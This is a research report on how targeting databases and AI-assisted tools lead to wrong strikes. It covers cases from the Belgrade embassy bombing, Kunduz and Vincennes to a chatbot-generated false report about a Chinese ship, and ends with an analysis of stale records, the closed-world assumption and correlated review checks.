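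The United States paid $4.5 million to the victims and their families and agreed to seek $28 million from Congress for the building, Dumbaugh reports. China never accepted the explanation. The ministry found it hard to believe that every level of review could miss the same mistake, and pointed out that the two buildings looked nothing alike. But reviewers who all consult one record will all miss the same thing, which weakens the first objection. A New York Times investigation, quoted by In These Times (2000), found no evidence that the attack was deliberate, although two European newspapers had reported that it was. However, the detailed account of how it happened comes entirely from the US government.

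### Kunduz: a correct entry that nobody consulted in time

The database was right about the hospital attacked in Kunduz. American special forces were helping Afghan troops retake the city from the Taliban. Before dawn on 3 October 2015, an AC-130U, a gunship that circles its target while firing, attacked a trauma hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders). U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) counted 30 dead and 37 wounded, while Doctors Without Borders (2016) put the dead at 42.

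The MSF hospital in Kunduz had been on Centcom's no-strike list since 28 October 2014. As the fighting grew worse, MSF also sent the hospital's coordinates to several American and Afghan commands, but none of this information reached the gunship. The crew had taken off 69 minutes early, without the usual briefing or current material, and an important communications system failed on the way. U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* found that the aircrew had no ready access to the no-strike database. Bowman (2016), in *U.S. Releases Final Report On Deadly Hospital Attack In Afghanistan*, reported that there was no list on board.

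The intended target was a compound about 400 metres from the hospital that American and Afghan forces believed the Taliban held. A controller on the ground radioed its grid reference. The gunship was flying a wide defensive pattern because of a threat from the ground, which made its sensors less precise, and the grid reference led to an empty field. The crew searched for a likelier target, saw a large complex some 300 metres away and asked whether that was the objective. Fifteen seconds later the controller said yes. Neither he nor his commander could see the complex, and the confirmation came from Afghan partners working from a verbal description.

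The crew had a second chance to identify the target once the aircraft was directly overhead. A crew member entered the grid reference again, and this time the sensor pointed to the correct compound, which looked to him like a prison. The crew asked for a description of the target and were told it had an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate on the north side. The hospital matched that well enough, so they went back to it. Bowman places this moment right before the shooting, but the inquiry's timeline puts at least 25 minutes between the two, enough time for the crew to read the hospital's coordinates to someone.

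According to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan, the crew did not tell any higher command the location it was actually aiming at until seconds before firing. A list on board could have identified the target as a hospital only if the crew had looked up the coordinates of the building in the gunsight. The grid reference from the ground was for the other compound, so looking that up would at most have shown a hospital 400 metres away, which the crew might well have found reassuring.

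The gunship's crew watched the hospital for 68 minutes and saw nine people walking about, none of whom did anything hostile. The controller declared them hostile because the compound was supposedly under Taliban control. A sensor operator complained that the controller was "being very vague". The gunship opened fire at 02:08 and fired 211 rounds in half an hour. MSF staff began calling American and other officials at 02:19, but the commands needed almost twenty minutes to work out which aircraft was shooting at what. The Intercept's *Pentagon Denies War Crimes Allegations in Kunduz Hospital Killings* (2016) reported that General Joseph Votel, Centcom's commander, later confirmed that no gunfire had come from the hospital.

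The military took administrative action against 16 people, one of them a general. The measures included removal from command, reprimands, counselling and retraining. Commanders sent five of the 16 out of Afghanistan and brought no criminal charges. U.S. Central Command explained that the errors were unintentional and that equipment failures had contributed.

### The Patriot shootdowns: a wrong label on the screen

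The Patriot cases come closest to overreliance in the ordinary sense, because the software was wrong and people acted on its output. Patriot is a ground-based air-defence system that tracks objects by radar and uses software to classify them as aircraft or types of missile. On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, an American battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

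A Royal Air Force board of inquiry into the first shootdown found that the software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because the criteria for that class were too broad. The crew operating the system therefore believed a missile was heading for them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The board thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

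The main check was identification friend or foe, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft answers automatically. The Tornado did not answer, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew also lacked the wider view of the airspace that might have shown a friendly jet returning. In the second case, the operators believed they were facing an Iraqi ballistic missile.

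A short 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, described Patriot's operating procedure as largely automatic, with crews trained to trust the software. The procedure was designed for heavy missile attacks, which a crew would not survive if it paused over each incoming missile. But Iraq fired few missiles, and many friendly aircraft were in the air. Both inquiries recommended changes to equipment, training and procedure, and there seems to be no public record that either crew was punished.

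### Vincennes: the system was right

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 during a gun battle with Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on the plane. The ship's Aegis system, then the most advanced naval air-defence system, recorded its own data. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's inquiry, could therefore compare what the crew remembered with what the system had measured.

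The recordings show the airliner climbing steadily after take-off and transmitting a civilian identification code, but several crew members reported a military jet, an F-14, descending towards the ship. If the captain had relied on the recorded altitude alone, he would have seen an aircraft gaining height, which would be unusual at the start of an attack. Trust in the machine cannot explain why people reported a descent when it showed a climb.

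Fogarty's report gave a psychological explanation for the mistake. After an operator announced a code associated with Iranian F-14s, people interpreted new information to fit the attack they expected, which the report called "scenario fulfillment". The report also put much of the blame on stress and fixation on a single task.

The equipment still played some part. The F-14 code was probably a genuine reply from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the airport that the airliner had just left. The operator seems to have left his equipment querying that spot while the airliner flew on, so he attributed the code to the wrong aircraft. The large screens did not show altitude, so crew members had to read it as a number on a small display and work out for themselves whether it was rising. Later analysts have suggested that the crew may also have read the altitude of the wrong aircraft.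 The system had changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to a distant American jet that really was descending, so anyone who typed the old number would have seen that jet's altitude.

If that last explanation is right, some of the crew did trust the computer but requested data on the wrong object. The evidence doesn't settle whether this happened. Either way, trusting the computer less would not have helped the passengers. The same was true to a lesser degree at Kunduz, where the sensor found the right compound but the crew relied on a spoken description instead.

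As a further check, the ship sent repeated radio warnings, but the airliner's pilots did not respond. An officer also suggested aloud that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the captain acknowledged him. The inquiry led to one proposed letter of censure, for the officer in charge of air defence, but the Secretary of Defense set it aside. The captain later received a medal for his time in command.

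### What inquiries are good for

An inquiry can establish the order of events if it has recordings. Without the Aegis data, investigators would probably have concluded that Flight 655 was descending, because several witnesses sincerely remembered a descent. The Kunduz investigators had the gunship's video and audio, interviews with more than 65 witnesses and over 3,000 pages of documents, so they could determine that a request and its answer came fifteen seconds apart.

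The institutions under investigation also influence what the public is told. General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, ordered the Kunduz inquiry, then approved only part of its general findings and replaced its recommendations. He wrote that the material he rejected was unrelated to the attack's immediate cause. In 1992 Admiral William Crowe, who had been chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1988, admitted on television that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters when it fired, contrary to the Navy's earlier account.

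Four disasters cannot show how often such errors happen. Hamre told Congress that NATO had struck over 900 targets and that only the embassy had been misidentified during target development, so the system had worked for 99.9 per cent of them. That rate may leave out errors nobody noticed, because a bomb on the wrong empty warehouse attracts far less attention than one on an embassy full of diplomats. Hamre also listed 30 cases of unintended damage, and in 14 of them the Pentagon had not yet determined whether people or hardware were at fault.

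Inquiries do not investigate the jets that a crew correctly let pass, or the wrong targets that a database search removed from a list, so readers cannot tell from these reports whether a tool prevents more errors than it causes. The Defense Science Board had this difficulty with Patriot. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units, which gave the system millions of chances to mislabel a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare fault could kill somebody. In the same war, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, apparently successfully each time. Researchers can at least count both the errors a tool prevents and those it causes in laboratory experiments on automation bias.

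The same gap makes it hard to judge how much each cause mattered. By Hamre's own account, reviewers did not normally question the location of any target, so his finding that they never questioned the embassy's location is less damning than it sounds. They had treated hundreds of other targets the same way, and as far as anyone knows, those targets were at the locations listed in their folders.

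## What is reported about tools in military use

There seems to be no published official inquiry, of the kind that followed Belgrade or Kunduz, into a case where newer software gave the wrong answer. Outsiders learn about these tools from journalists with anonymous sources, groups that count strikes and deaths, and short statements by the militaries.

### The report about the Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that falsely claimed a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The claim came from a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September. Their sources are anonymous, and the Pentagon did not respond to their questions.

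The episode began when a special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence that Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii had supplied on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and identified the cargo as nuclear components. According to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. A former senior official thought it hardly mattered whether the chatbot was commercial. He described the government's own tools as "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China with false*.

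Retellings of CNN's story differ on whether the analyst or the chatbot combined the public and secret material. The Indian Express says the analyst fed both to the chatbot, while Hindustan Times says the chatbot drew on signals intelligence in government holdings. An analyst who pasted in the intercepts could have checked the answer against them. If the software searched for the intercepts itself, the analyst may never have seen them and would have needed references to each one to check the answer. The tool would also have needed access to classified files, so it is less likely to have been an ordinary public chatbot.

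CNN's sources called the error a hallucination, but the model may not have invented any cargo. The manifest might, for example, have listed vacuum pumps, which can be used to pack food or enrich uranium. A model asked whether such cargo could belong to a weapons programme might reasonably answer yes, and a later summary might drop the "could". The analyst's actual question is not public.

The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Officers trust such reports, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian version of the CNN story. The reformatting added no evidence, but it made the claim look better supported. Readers who would be careful with a chatbot's reply tend to assume that a trained person has weighed the sources in a standard report.

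CNN reported that armed personnel got ready to board the ship and that military aircraft took off. Each detail appears to rest on two people, if the newsletter *"Entirely False" Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026) counted CNN's sources correctly. One source called the report "entirely false" and, in most versions of the story, said it "almost started a war", which is a judgement about how China might have reacted. CNN described a boarding operation, but some outlets went further. Engadget wrote that the US nearly attacked the ship, and The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* mentioned World War III.

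Shortly before the boarding was due to start, officials examined the report more closely and found that AI had generated it and that the cargo identification was wrong. The Indian Express credits more experienced analysts with catching the mistake. Nobody has explained what prompted the closer look. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that it is also unknown what checks the report had passed before it reached the people planning the boarding.

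The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* treats the affair as only a misuse of resources because the mistake was caught early. That is fair in this case, since people did check and the check worked. But boarding a Chinese ship in wartime is unusual, and senior people were bound to ask what justified it. A single building on a list of more than 1,000 targets, like the school in Minab, gets much less attention and might not get the same check.

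One of CNN's sources said that similar hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, but did not say how many. Others said that the tools put analysts under pressure to publish faster and that analysts, especially young ones, trust the answers too readily. Senior people often make this kind of complaint about junior ones, but experiments can test whether it is true.

### Lavender and the Gospel

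The most specific published numbers on how people review a tool's output come from Israel's war in Gaza. They appear in *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation by Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. The investigation relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Abraham reported that one system, the Gospel, recommends buildings to strike, and another, Lavender, rates people in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they are to belong to an armed group.

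According to the officers, Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants at its peak. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred by hand and found that about 90 per cent belonged to an armed group. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure the person was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their military wings.

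Taken at face value, these figures imply that some 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on the list. Checking all 37,000 at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks for one person. Checking that each target was male would also have missed most of the errors the officers described. Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and men who shared a militant's name, and nearly all of these people would be male.

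The 10 per cent error rate is less certain than it looks. A sample of several hundred is large enough for a rough estimate, but the checkers had to decide who counted as a member, presumably from much the same intelligence as the system used. The officers also said that the army sometimes defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and that the system then marked more civil defence staff and police. An error rate measured under one definition is a poor guide to the rate under another. The 37,000 figure is a count of people marked, and the number whom the army attacked on that basis is not public.

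The Israeli military rejected the account. It told the Guardian that it used no artificial intelligence system to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The dispute is partly over terminology, since software that cross-references sources to show who may be a militant is an inference tool as this report uses the term, whether or not the military calls it artificial intelligence. The dispute over review is factual, and the rule does not settle it, because an officer could have spent only 20 seconds on a target despite the rule.

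Later evidence makes the flat denial harder to accept. The Guardian found a recording of a talk from early 2023 in which a colonel in Israel's signals intelligence unit explained how his team had used machine learning to find members of Hamas. They started from known members, looked for people with similar features and ranked the results. He said this had produced more than 200 new targets in the 2021 fighting in Gaza, and stressed that people made the decisions. The talk confirms that such a method existed, but it came too early to show how long reviews took after October 2023.

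The Gospel is less disputed, since the Israeli military described it on its own website in November 2023 as a way of producing targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new machinery produced 100 in a day. No comparable error rate for the Gospel seems to be public.

In February 2025, the Associated Press reported a mistake that an Israeli intelligence officer had caught. The only item that seemed to incriminate several people was a spreadsheet in their files whose Arabic title meant "finals". Like the false report about the ship, it looked like evidence until someone opened it and found a list of about 1,000 students sitting exams.

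These reports do not show which Israeli strikes depended on software. Just Security describes an Israeli missile that killed a grandmother and three granddaughters in southern Lebanon in November 2023, after the family had loaded jugs of water into a car. There were reports of AI-assisted targeting at the time, but outsiders cannot know how the military selected that car.

### Maven in Somalia

Another approach is to compare the number of deaths before and after a military adopts a tool, rather than examine individual strikes. Shabibi (2026) did this for Somalia in *Maven's dawn*, using records from Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm. The Intercept published the same analysis as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026).

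According to *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, the US brought Maven's software to Baledogle, a Somali airbase where American special forces were stationed, in December 2017. This was an early version of Maven for drone video, not the planning system that Central Command used against Iran in 2026.

Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the comparison. The last row of the table can be derived from the other rows.

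| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The minimum estimate of civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the old rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for about 19.

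The rise in the share of harmful strikes could be due to chance. About nine of the 64 earlier strikes, or one in seven, were harmful, and four more would have made the earlier share equal to the later one. If strikes were independent, a gap this large would appear about three times in ten even with no real change. The rise in the number of strikes is better supported, and it fits Maven's purpose, which Shabibi notes was to find more targets and find them faster.

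But earlier in 2017, President Trump had also designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also made more use of private contractors. The Intercept (2025) had earlier linked a tripling of attacks in Somalia to Trump's relaxed targeting principles, without mentioning software.

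The timing suggests that the looser rules caused at least some of the increase in strikes. The War Horse, also using Airwars data, gives 19 strikes for 2016. If both counts use the same definition, around 45 of the 64 strikes in the "before" period took place in 2017, when the rules were already loosening and Maven had mostly not arrived. Strikes would then have risen proportionally more between 2016 and 2017, from 19 to about 45, than they did after Maven arrived, when they reached about 76 a year. Monthly counts would show this much better than two-year totals.

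It would be better still to compare Somalia with a country where the rules loosened but Maven was never used. Iraq and Syria, the obvious candidates, don't quite work. The Intercept reports that civilian casualty counts rose there too, but Maven also reached both countries in December 2017. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes a broader study of 884 American and coalition air operations, which linked the civilian toll to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much harm commanders may accept. This link makes the rules a plausible cause but doesn't rule out Maven as another.

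Poor information on the ground is another possible cause. A senior Somali security official told The Nation, in *Death From Above*, that there was "not enough intelligence to justify kinetic strikes", meaning attacks with weapons. If that was true throughout, software that found more vehicles would have given commanders more opportunities to strike without showing who was inside.

The counts depend on which reports one believes. Airwars' archived page *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths over more than 18 years, based on 37 incidents that US forces confirmed or for which Airwars judged the reporting fair. The November analysis gives a minimum of 104 for just four years. It presumably includes incidents with weaker evidence, which matters if local reporting improved or worsened around 2017. The Airwars page lists the US military's own figure as five deaths, which is almost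 certainly too low. According to The Intercept (2019), for example, US Africa Command announced after a strike in August 2018 that no civilians had died and dismissed allegations to the contrary, although Amnesty International had interviewed seven people about the strike, some of them witnesses.

Bot Mutiny relays Manson's finding that Maven's first models detected objects with an accuracy below 30 per cent in unfamiliar terrain, and at times below 10 per cent. These figures do not apply to Somalia, because the developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from that country. Low accuracy could also mean either that a model misses most trucks, which gives commanders fewer targets, or that it labels bushes as trucks, which gives them false targets that someone has to catch.

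Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. His remark supports the idea that the military tested immature software where mistakes would have fewer consequences for it, but is not evidence that any particular mistake killed someone.

To judge Maven's effect, outsiders would need to know which of the 153 strikes used it. The Pentagon rarely discloses this, and Shabibi concedes that establishing AI's role across enough cases is "nigh impossible". He therefore concludes only that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is correct, but these data could hardly have provided such evidence. If Maven had prevented ten deaths while the looser rules caused sixty, the table would look much the same. Palantir, which took over much of the work after Google left in 2018, told Airwars and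 The Intercept that its technology was critical to protecting civilians, but it gave no figures with which to test the claim.

Even when a military says whether it used AI in a strike, the answer can be hard to use. On 2 February 2024 an American strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a student. Around that time Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that the command was using computer vision to find possible threats and called Maven "exceptionally critical to our function", as quoted in Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. A spokesperson later told Airwars that a comprehensive investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". Both statements may be true, since a command can use a tool widely without using it every time. But if nobody logged Maven's use, investigators would have found no indication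 of it even if it had been used. Jessica Dorsey, a specialist in international law quoted in The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’*, argues that a state has a responsibility to know whether it used AI in a strike.

### The vehicle at Barisha

A published account does describe what Maven detected in one older strike. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a 35-year-old farm worker called Barakat home from an olive press. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

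Helicopters fired on Barakat's vehicle, killing his friends Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and part of the use of his left hand. He told the American broadcaster NPR that he had only been trying to escape death. The military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but has never released the result.

Maven's part in the raid became public only in 2026, through Manson's book. Shabibi combines Manson's account of the detection with Barakat's account of the attack and treats the vehicle in both as the same one. This is a natural reading, but the military has not confirmed that it was the same vehicle.

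If the published account is right, the software correctly reported a vehicle. According to that account, the ground commander then inferred that its occupants were a threat to the raid, while he was in the middle of a dangerous operation and had very little time. A prompt from a detector may have made the vehicle seem more suspicious than it would have seemed to someone who had watched it drive down the road. That would be a form of overreliance, because the correct detection of a vehicle would have been treated as a finding that it was hostile. It is also possible that the commander would have attacked any vehicle so close to the compound, however he had learned of it, but without Maven he might not have learned of this one at all.

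### Which mistakes become public

The cases above cannot show how often tools like these mislead people. The number of errors that outsiders hear about depends on how often militaries use the software, how often it makes serious errors, and how often someone discloses them, all of which are unknown. The false report about the Chinese ship would be one of about two serious false reports if half of them reach the press, but one of about a hundred if only 1% do.

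Little information is public about total use. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million personnel used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general chatbot platform, in five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. Most of those prompts probably had nothing to do with intelligence, and it is unclear whether the analyst in the ship case used the platform. There is no public count for the classified systems, where personnel ask the relevant questions.

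People mostly leak what alarms them. A false report that nearly put armed Americans on a Chinese ship is alarming enough for several people to risk their careers over it, but one that sends a drone to look at an empty harbour for an afternoon is not. Prevented errors rarely appear in leaks, as in official inquiries, because there is little to disclose when a planner deletes a target after a tool identifies it as a clinic.

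Most reports of the successes that do become public come from people who sell the tools or have a reason to defend them. Fortune (2024) opens an article on AI in American intelligence with a Silicon Valley firm whose software far outperformed human analysts at tracing illicit Chinese fentanyl. The result may be entirely sound, but the article would not have opened with a failed trial.

Such claims also tend to be about output. Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* quotes Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, as saying that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, and that in the Iran war one person did the equivalent work for twice as many in two weeks. If that person worked twelve hours a day without a break, each target got about five minutes. Sankar may have meant only the matching of weapons to targets, with other people checking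 the intelligence, but either way his figures don't measure accuracy.

A fair assessment would also need the error rate of people working without the tools. Analysts wrote false reports long before chatbots existed, and American intelligence was badly wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2002. An unaided analyst might have misread the same manifest, but more slowly. CNN's sources clearly doubt this, but neither they nor Airwars nor Abraham's officers could offer a comparison.

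## How a definite answer comes to be wrong

An inference tool can return a wrong answer even when every part of it works as designed. Usually the records about a site don't match the site itself, and the tool presents the error as a definite answer. At least six kinds of error can cause this mismatch, and several can affect the same building.

Barracks 4, an invented example, is a two-storey block at the edge of a naval compound. The navy left it in 2015 and a primary school moved in, but the target database still has the old entry.

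### A stale record

An analyst correctly listed Barracks 4 as a barracks in 2014, but nobody updated the entry when the navy moved out. A tool that reads the entry in 2026 returns "barracks". This matches the database but is wrong about the building, because the tool has turned "an entry from 2014 lists this building as a barracks" into "this building is a barracks".

Errors accumulate even when change is slow. If one building in a thousand changes its function each year (an invented rate), about 10 of 1,000 entries will be wrong after ten years without updates.

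An entry in a target database may go unedited for ten years only because nobody expected a war there, so a long period without edits may not mean that the entry is complete. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023), a survey of research on gaps in databases, lists an unchanged number of facts over recent editions as one of several weak signals that none is missing. That inference is reasonable for a database like Wikidata, which many people edit.

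*Analytic Standards* (2015), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets for American intelligence agencies, lists the age of information among the things analysts should describe about their sources. Analysts can state the age in a written assessment, but a marker on a map often has no room for it.

At Minab, the age of the records may not have been hidden. According to a CNN report carried by KEYT, the warnings that commanders allegedly ignored were in the databases themselves. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) places the warnings in the platform used to develop targets.

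An alert that depends only on a record's age is easy to ignore, though. Suppose 600 of 1,000 records are old enough to trigger one, and all 10 wrong records are among them. Only one alert in 60 points to a real error, so a commander who ignores a single alert will rarely approve a wrong target as a result. Ignoring all 600 would still mean approving 10 wrong targets.

### An empty result read as "none exists"

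Here is a small part of the invented database, with distances from a point that planners want to check.

| Facility | Category | Free text | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barracks 4 | Barracks | Two storeys, paved yard | 20 m |
| Storehouse 2 | Storage | Roof replaced | 140 m |
| Clinic | Medical | Serves base personnel | 220 m |
| Pier 1 | Naval pier | Two berths | 310 m |

An analyst searches for every facility within 500 metres of a point whose category is "school". The software compares each row's category with that word and returns no rows. There are children in a building 20 metres from the point, but the data lists the building under a military code. The search has worked correctly. The mistake comes when the analyst, or a program that turns tables into sentences, reads the empty table as "there are no schools within 500 metres".

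That reading depends on the closed-world assumption, which treats a statement as false if nothing in the database proves it. Reiter (1977) defined this assumption formally in *On Closed World Data Bases* and gave the example of an airline database with no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse. Users can conclude that flight 103 does not connect those cities, because an airline has a complete record of its own flights. The rule also saves a great deal of storage, because the database doesn't have to list every pair of cities that a flight does not connect.

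Reiter stated clearly that the rule presumes total knowledge of the subject. He thought most applications met this condition, and he was probably right about timetables and payrolls. But a database is unlikely to have a complete record of a foreign town's schools, particularly if it was built to track naval bases.

The alternative is the open-world assumption, under which a missing statement may be true or false, so the same search would return "no school on record; unknown whether one exists".

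The choice between the two assumptions also affects how definite an answer looks. Suppose an informant reports that the town's school is now in either Barracks 4 or Storehouse 2. Under the open-world assumption, software can return that either-or answer. Reiter proved that under the closed-world assumption, a minimal answer (one with nothing superfluous) never has this form. The software cannot prove that the school is in Barracks 4, so it assumes that it isn't, and it does the same for Storehouse 2. Together, these assumptions contradict the informant's report. Reiter showed that such contradictions cannot arise if a database excludes either-or statements like this one. An ordinary table already excludes them, so the informant's report would be recorded in free text, where a search by category misses it, or not recorded at all.

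Razniewski and colleagues point out that the open-world assumption never permits the answer "no". A tool that returned "unknown" for schools near all 1,000 targets would be correct but almost useless, and its users would probably soon read "unknown" as "no".

The survey therefore describes compromises that treat only some parts of a database as complete. For example, a database might include the statement "includes every public school in this district as of September 2025". An empty result inside that district would then mean that there was no public school at that time, while an empty result elsewhere would mean "unknown".

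An easier compromise is to assume that if a database has at least one value for some property, it has them all. This often works, and it is safe for properties that can only have one value, such as a person's birthplace. It fails for Barracks 4. The database lists one function for the building, "barracks", so the software would conclude that the building has no other function and is not a school. The survey's definitions assume that everything in a database is true, and a stale record breaks that assumption. Treating missing records as unknown doesn't correct false ones, so even an open-world tool would wrongly conclude that the building is not a school if it had a rule that each building has one main function.

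An empty result is some evidence that no school is nearby, and its strength depends on recall, the share of real schools that the database contains. Suppose the chance of a school within the search radius is one in ten before anyone looks. An empty result lowers that chance to about half a per cent if recall is 95 per cent, but only to about 6 per cent if recall is 40 per cent.

A method that biologists use to count fish can also estimate recall. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked. Suppose the database lists 60 schools in a province, and aid workers visit 50 schools there, 30 of which are in the database. The database then probably contains about 60 per cent of the province's schools, which puts the total at about 100. The method works only if the second sample comes from the real world. If the aid workers had picked their schools from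 the database, all 50 would be in it, and recall would look perfect.

A database's average coverage can also mislead for a building like Barracks 4. Schools on former military land are the most likely to have a military code, so a database could contain 95 per cent of all schools but hardly any of those on former military land.

The absence of a warning is also an empty result. It is mildly reassuring if the tool has searched for inconsistencies and found none, but the screen may look exactly the same if the tool never searched. Users may not know whether it did. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts told the Los Angeles Times that users of tools like Maven often come to understand them differently from what the contract provides.

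### A correction in an unlinked system

Suppose that in 2019 an imagery analyst noticed painted walls at Barracks 4 and wrote "possible school" in her imagery software. Somebody in the organisation then has the right answer, or most of it, but a tool that searches only the official target database will still return "barracks". The same would have happened with the 2019 remark about Minab.

According to the Los Angeles Times, the revised American targeting doctrine states that "no single interoperable solution has emerged or been established" for the many systems involved.

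Connecting the systems would help, but it would not settle which answer is right. The remark is attached to a picture, while the database entry has an identification number, so software must first work out that both concern the same building. It then needs a rule for when they disagree. If it always uses the official entry, it ignores the remark. If it uses the newest text, a careless remark can remove a real barracks from the list, and an analyst who corrects a spelling mistake in the official entry can make "barracks" the newest answer again. Showing both with their dates is better, but somebody then has to decide between them, and for a large database that could mean thousands of decisions.

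Corrections to an official entry can also fail to reach local copies. If a planner exports a list of targets in January and an analyst fixes the official entry in March, the planner's copy will still include the barracks in April. This is presumably one reason the doctrine discourages reliance on local databases.

### A record matched to the wrong building

Even a current record can produce a wrong answer if someone matches it to the wrong building. Someone has to convert the address to coordinates, then identify the building at those coordinates. In Belgrade, an officer got the first step wrong by guessing about house numbers.

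Software that combines databases has to make these matches in bulk, often by distance, but no single distance limit suits every case. If the software treats two records as the same building whenever their coordinates lie within 50 metres of each other, it will merge neighbouring buildings in a crowded compound. A 10-metre limit would avoid that but miss true matches, because one register may place a school at its street gate and another at the centre of its roof.

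A wrong merge can leave a school recorded under a military label, as in the earlier Harbour Road example. A missed match causes a different harm. Suppose a town register gives the school's location as its gate, 60 metres from the reference point of Barracks 4.

If the software does not match the two names, the planner sees a barracks with a school 60 metres away. Many programs assume that different names refer to different things, which is usually right, but here both names refer to the same building. The planner might choose a smaller, more accurate weapon to spare the school, and the weapon would then hit it, even though the display showed a school in roughly the right place and she took it seriously.

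### One source counted several times

Suppose a 2018 country study repeats the 2014 entry for Barracks 4. In 2021, someone consults the entry and labels a satellite image of the building "barracks". A 2025 summary cites the study and the image. The folder now has four documents that identify the building as a barracks, all based on what one analyst saw in 2014.

Agreement is strong evidence only if the sources could have disagreed. Suppose a building is equally likely to be a barracks or a school, and five sources are each right 80 per cent of the time. If all five report a barracks, the odds that it is one are 1,024 to 1 if they reported independently, but only 4 to 1 if four of them copied the fifth. Software that counts agreeing documents without tracing where they came from would calculate a 99.9 per cent probability in both cases, although the correct figure in the second is 80 per cent.

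The reports about ignored alerts at Minab have the same weakness. KEYT and The New Arab both rely on CNN, so together they amount to one report based on three anonymous sources.

A large number of inputs does not solve the problem. Maven combines more than 150, according to the Los Angeles Times, but if the target database supplies the labels for many of them, they are not 150 independent pieces of evidence about a building. Officials also told the newspaper that Maven sits between the first intelligence inputs and the later stages of review, so later reviewers may be checking information that already contains the error.

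Suppose that 10 of 1,000 records are wrong and that each record goes through five checks. If the checks are independent and each catches half the errors that reach it, about 0.3 errors remain on average (10 × (½)⁵). The other rows change only what the checks have in common.

| How the five checks work | Errors left out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Each catches half, independently of the others | 0.3 |
| Each catches half, but always the same half | 5 |
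| Six errors get independent checks; for the other four, every check relies on the same wrong record | 4.2 |
| Every check relies on the same wrong record | 10 |

Each reviewer in the top two rows catches half the errors, but one group as a whole misses about 16 times as many as the other. Testing the reviewers one at a time would not reveal this difference. In the third row, a sixth reviewer would lower the total only from 4.2 to 4.1. A reviewer with a different source would lower it far more.

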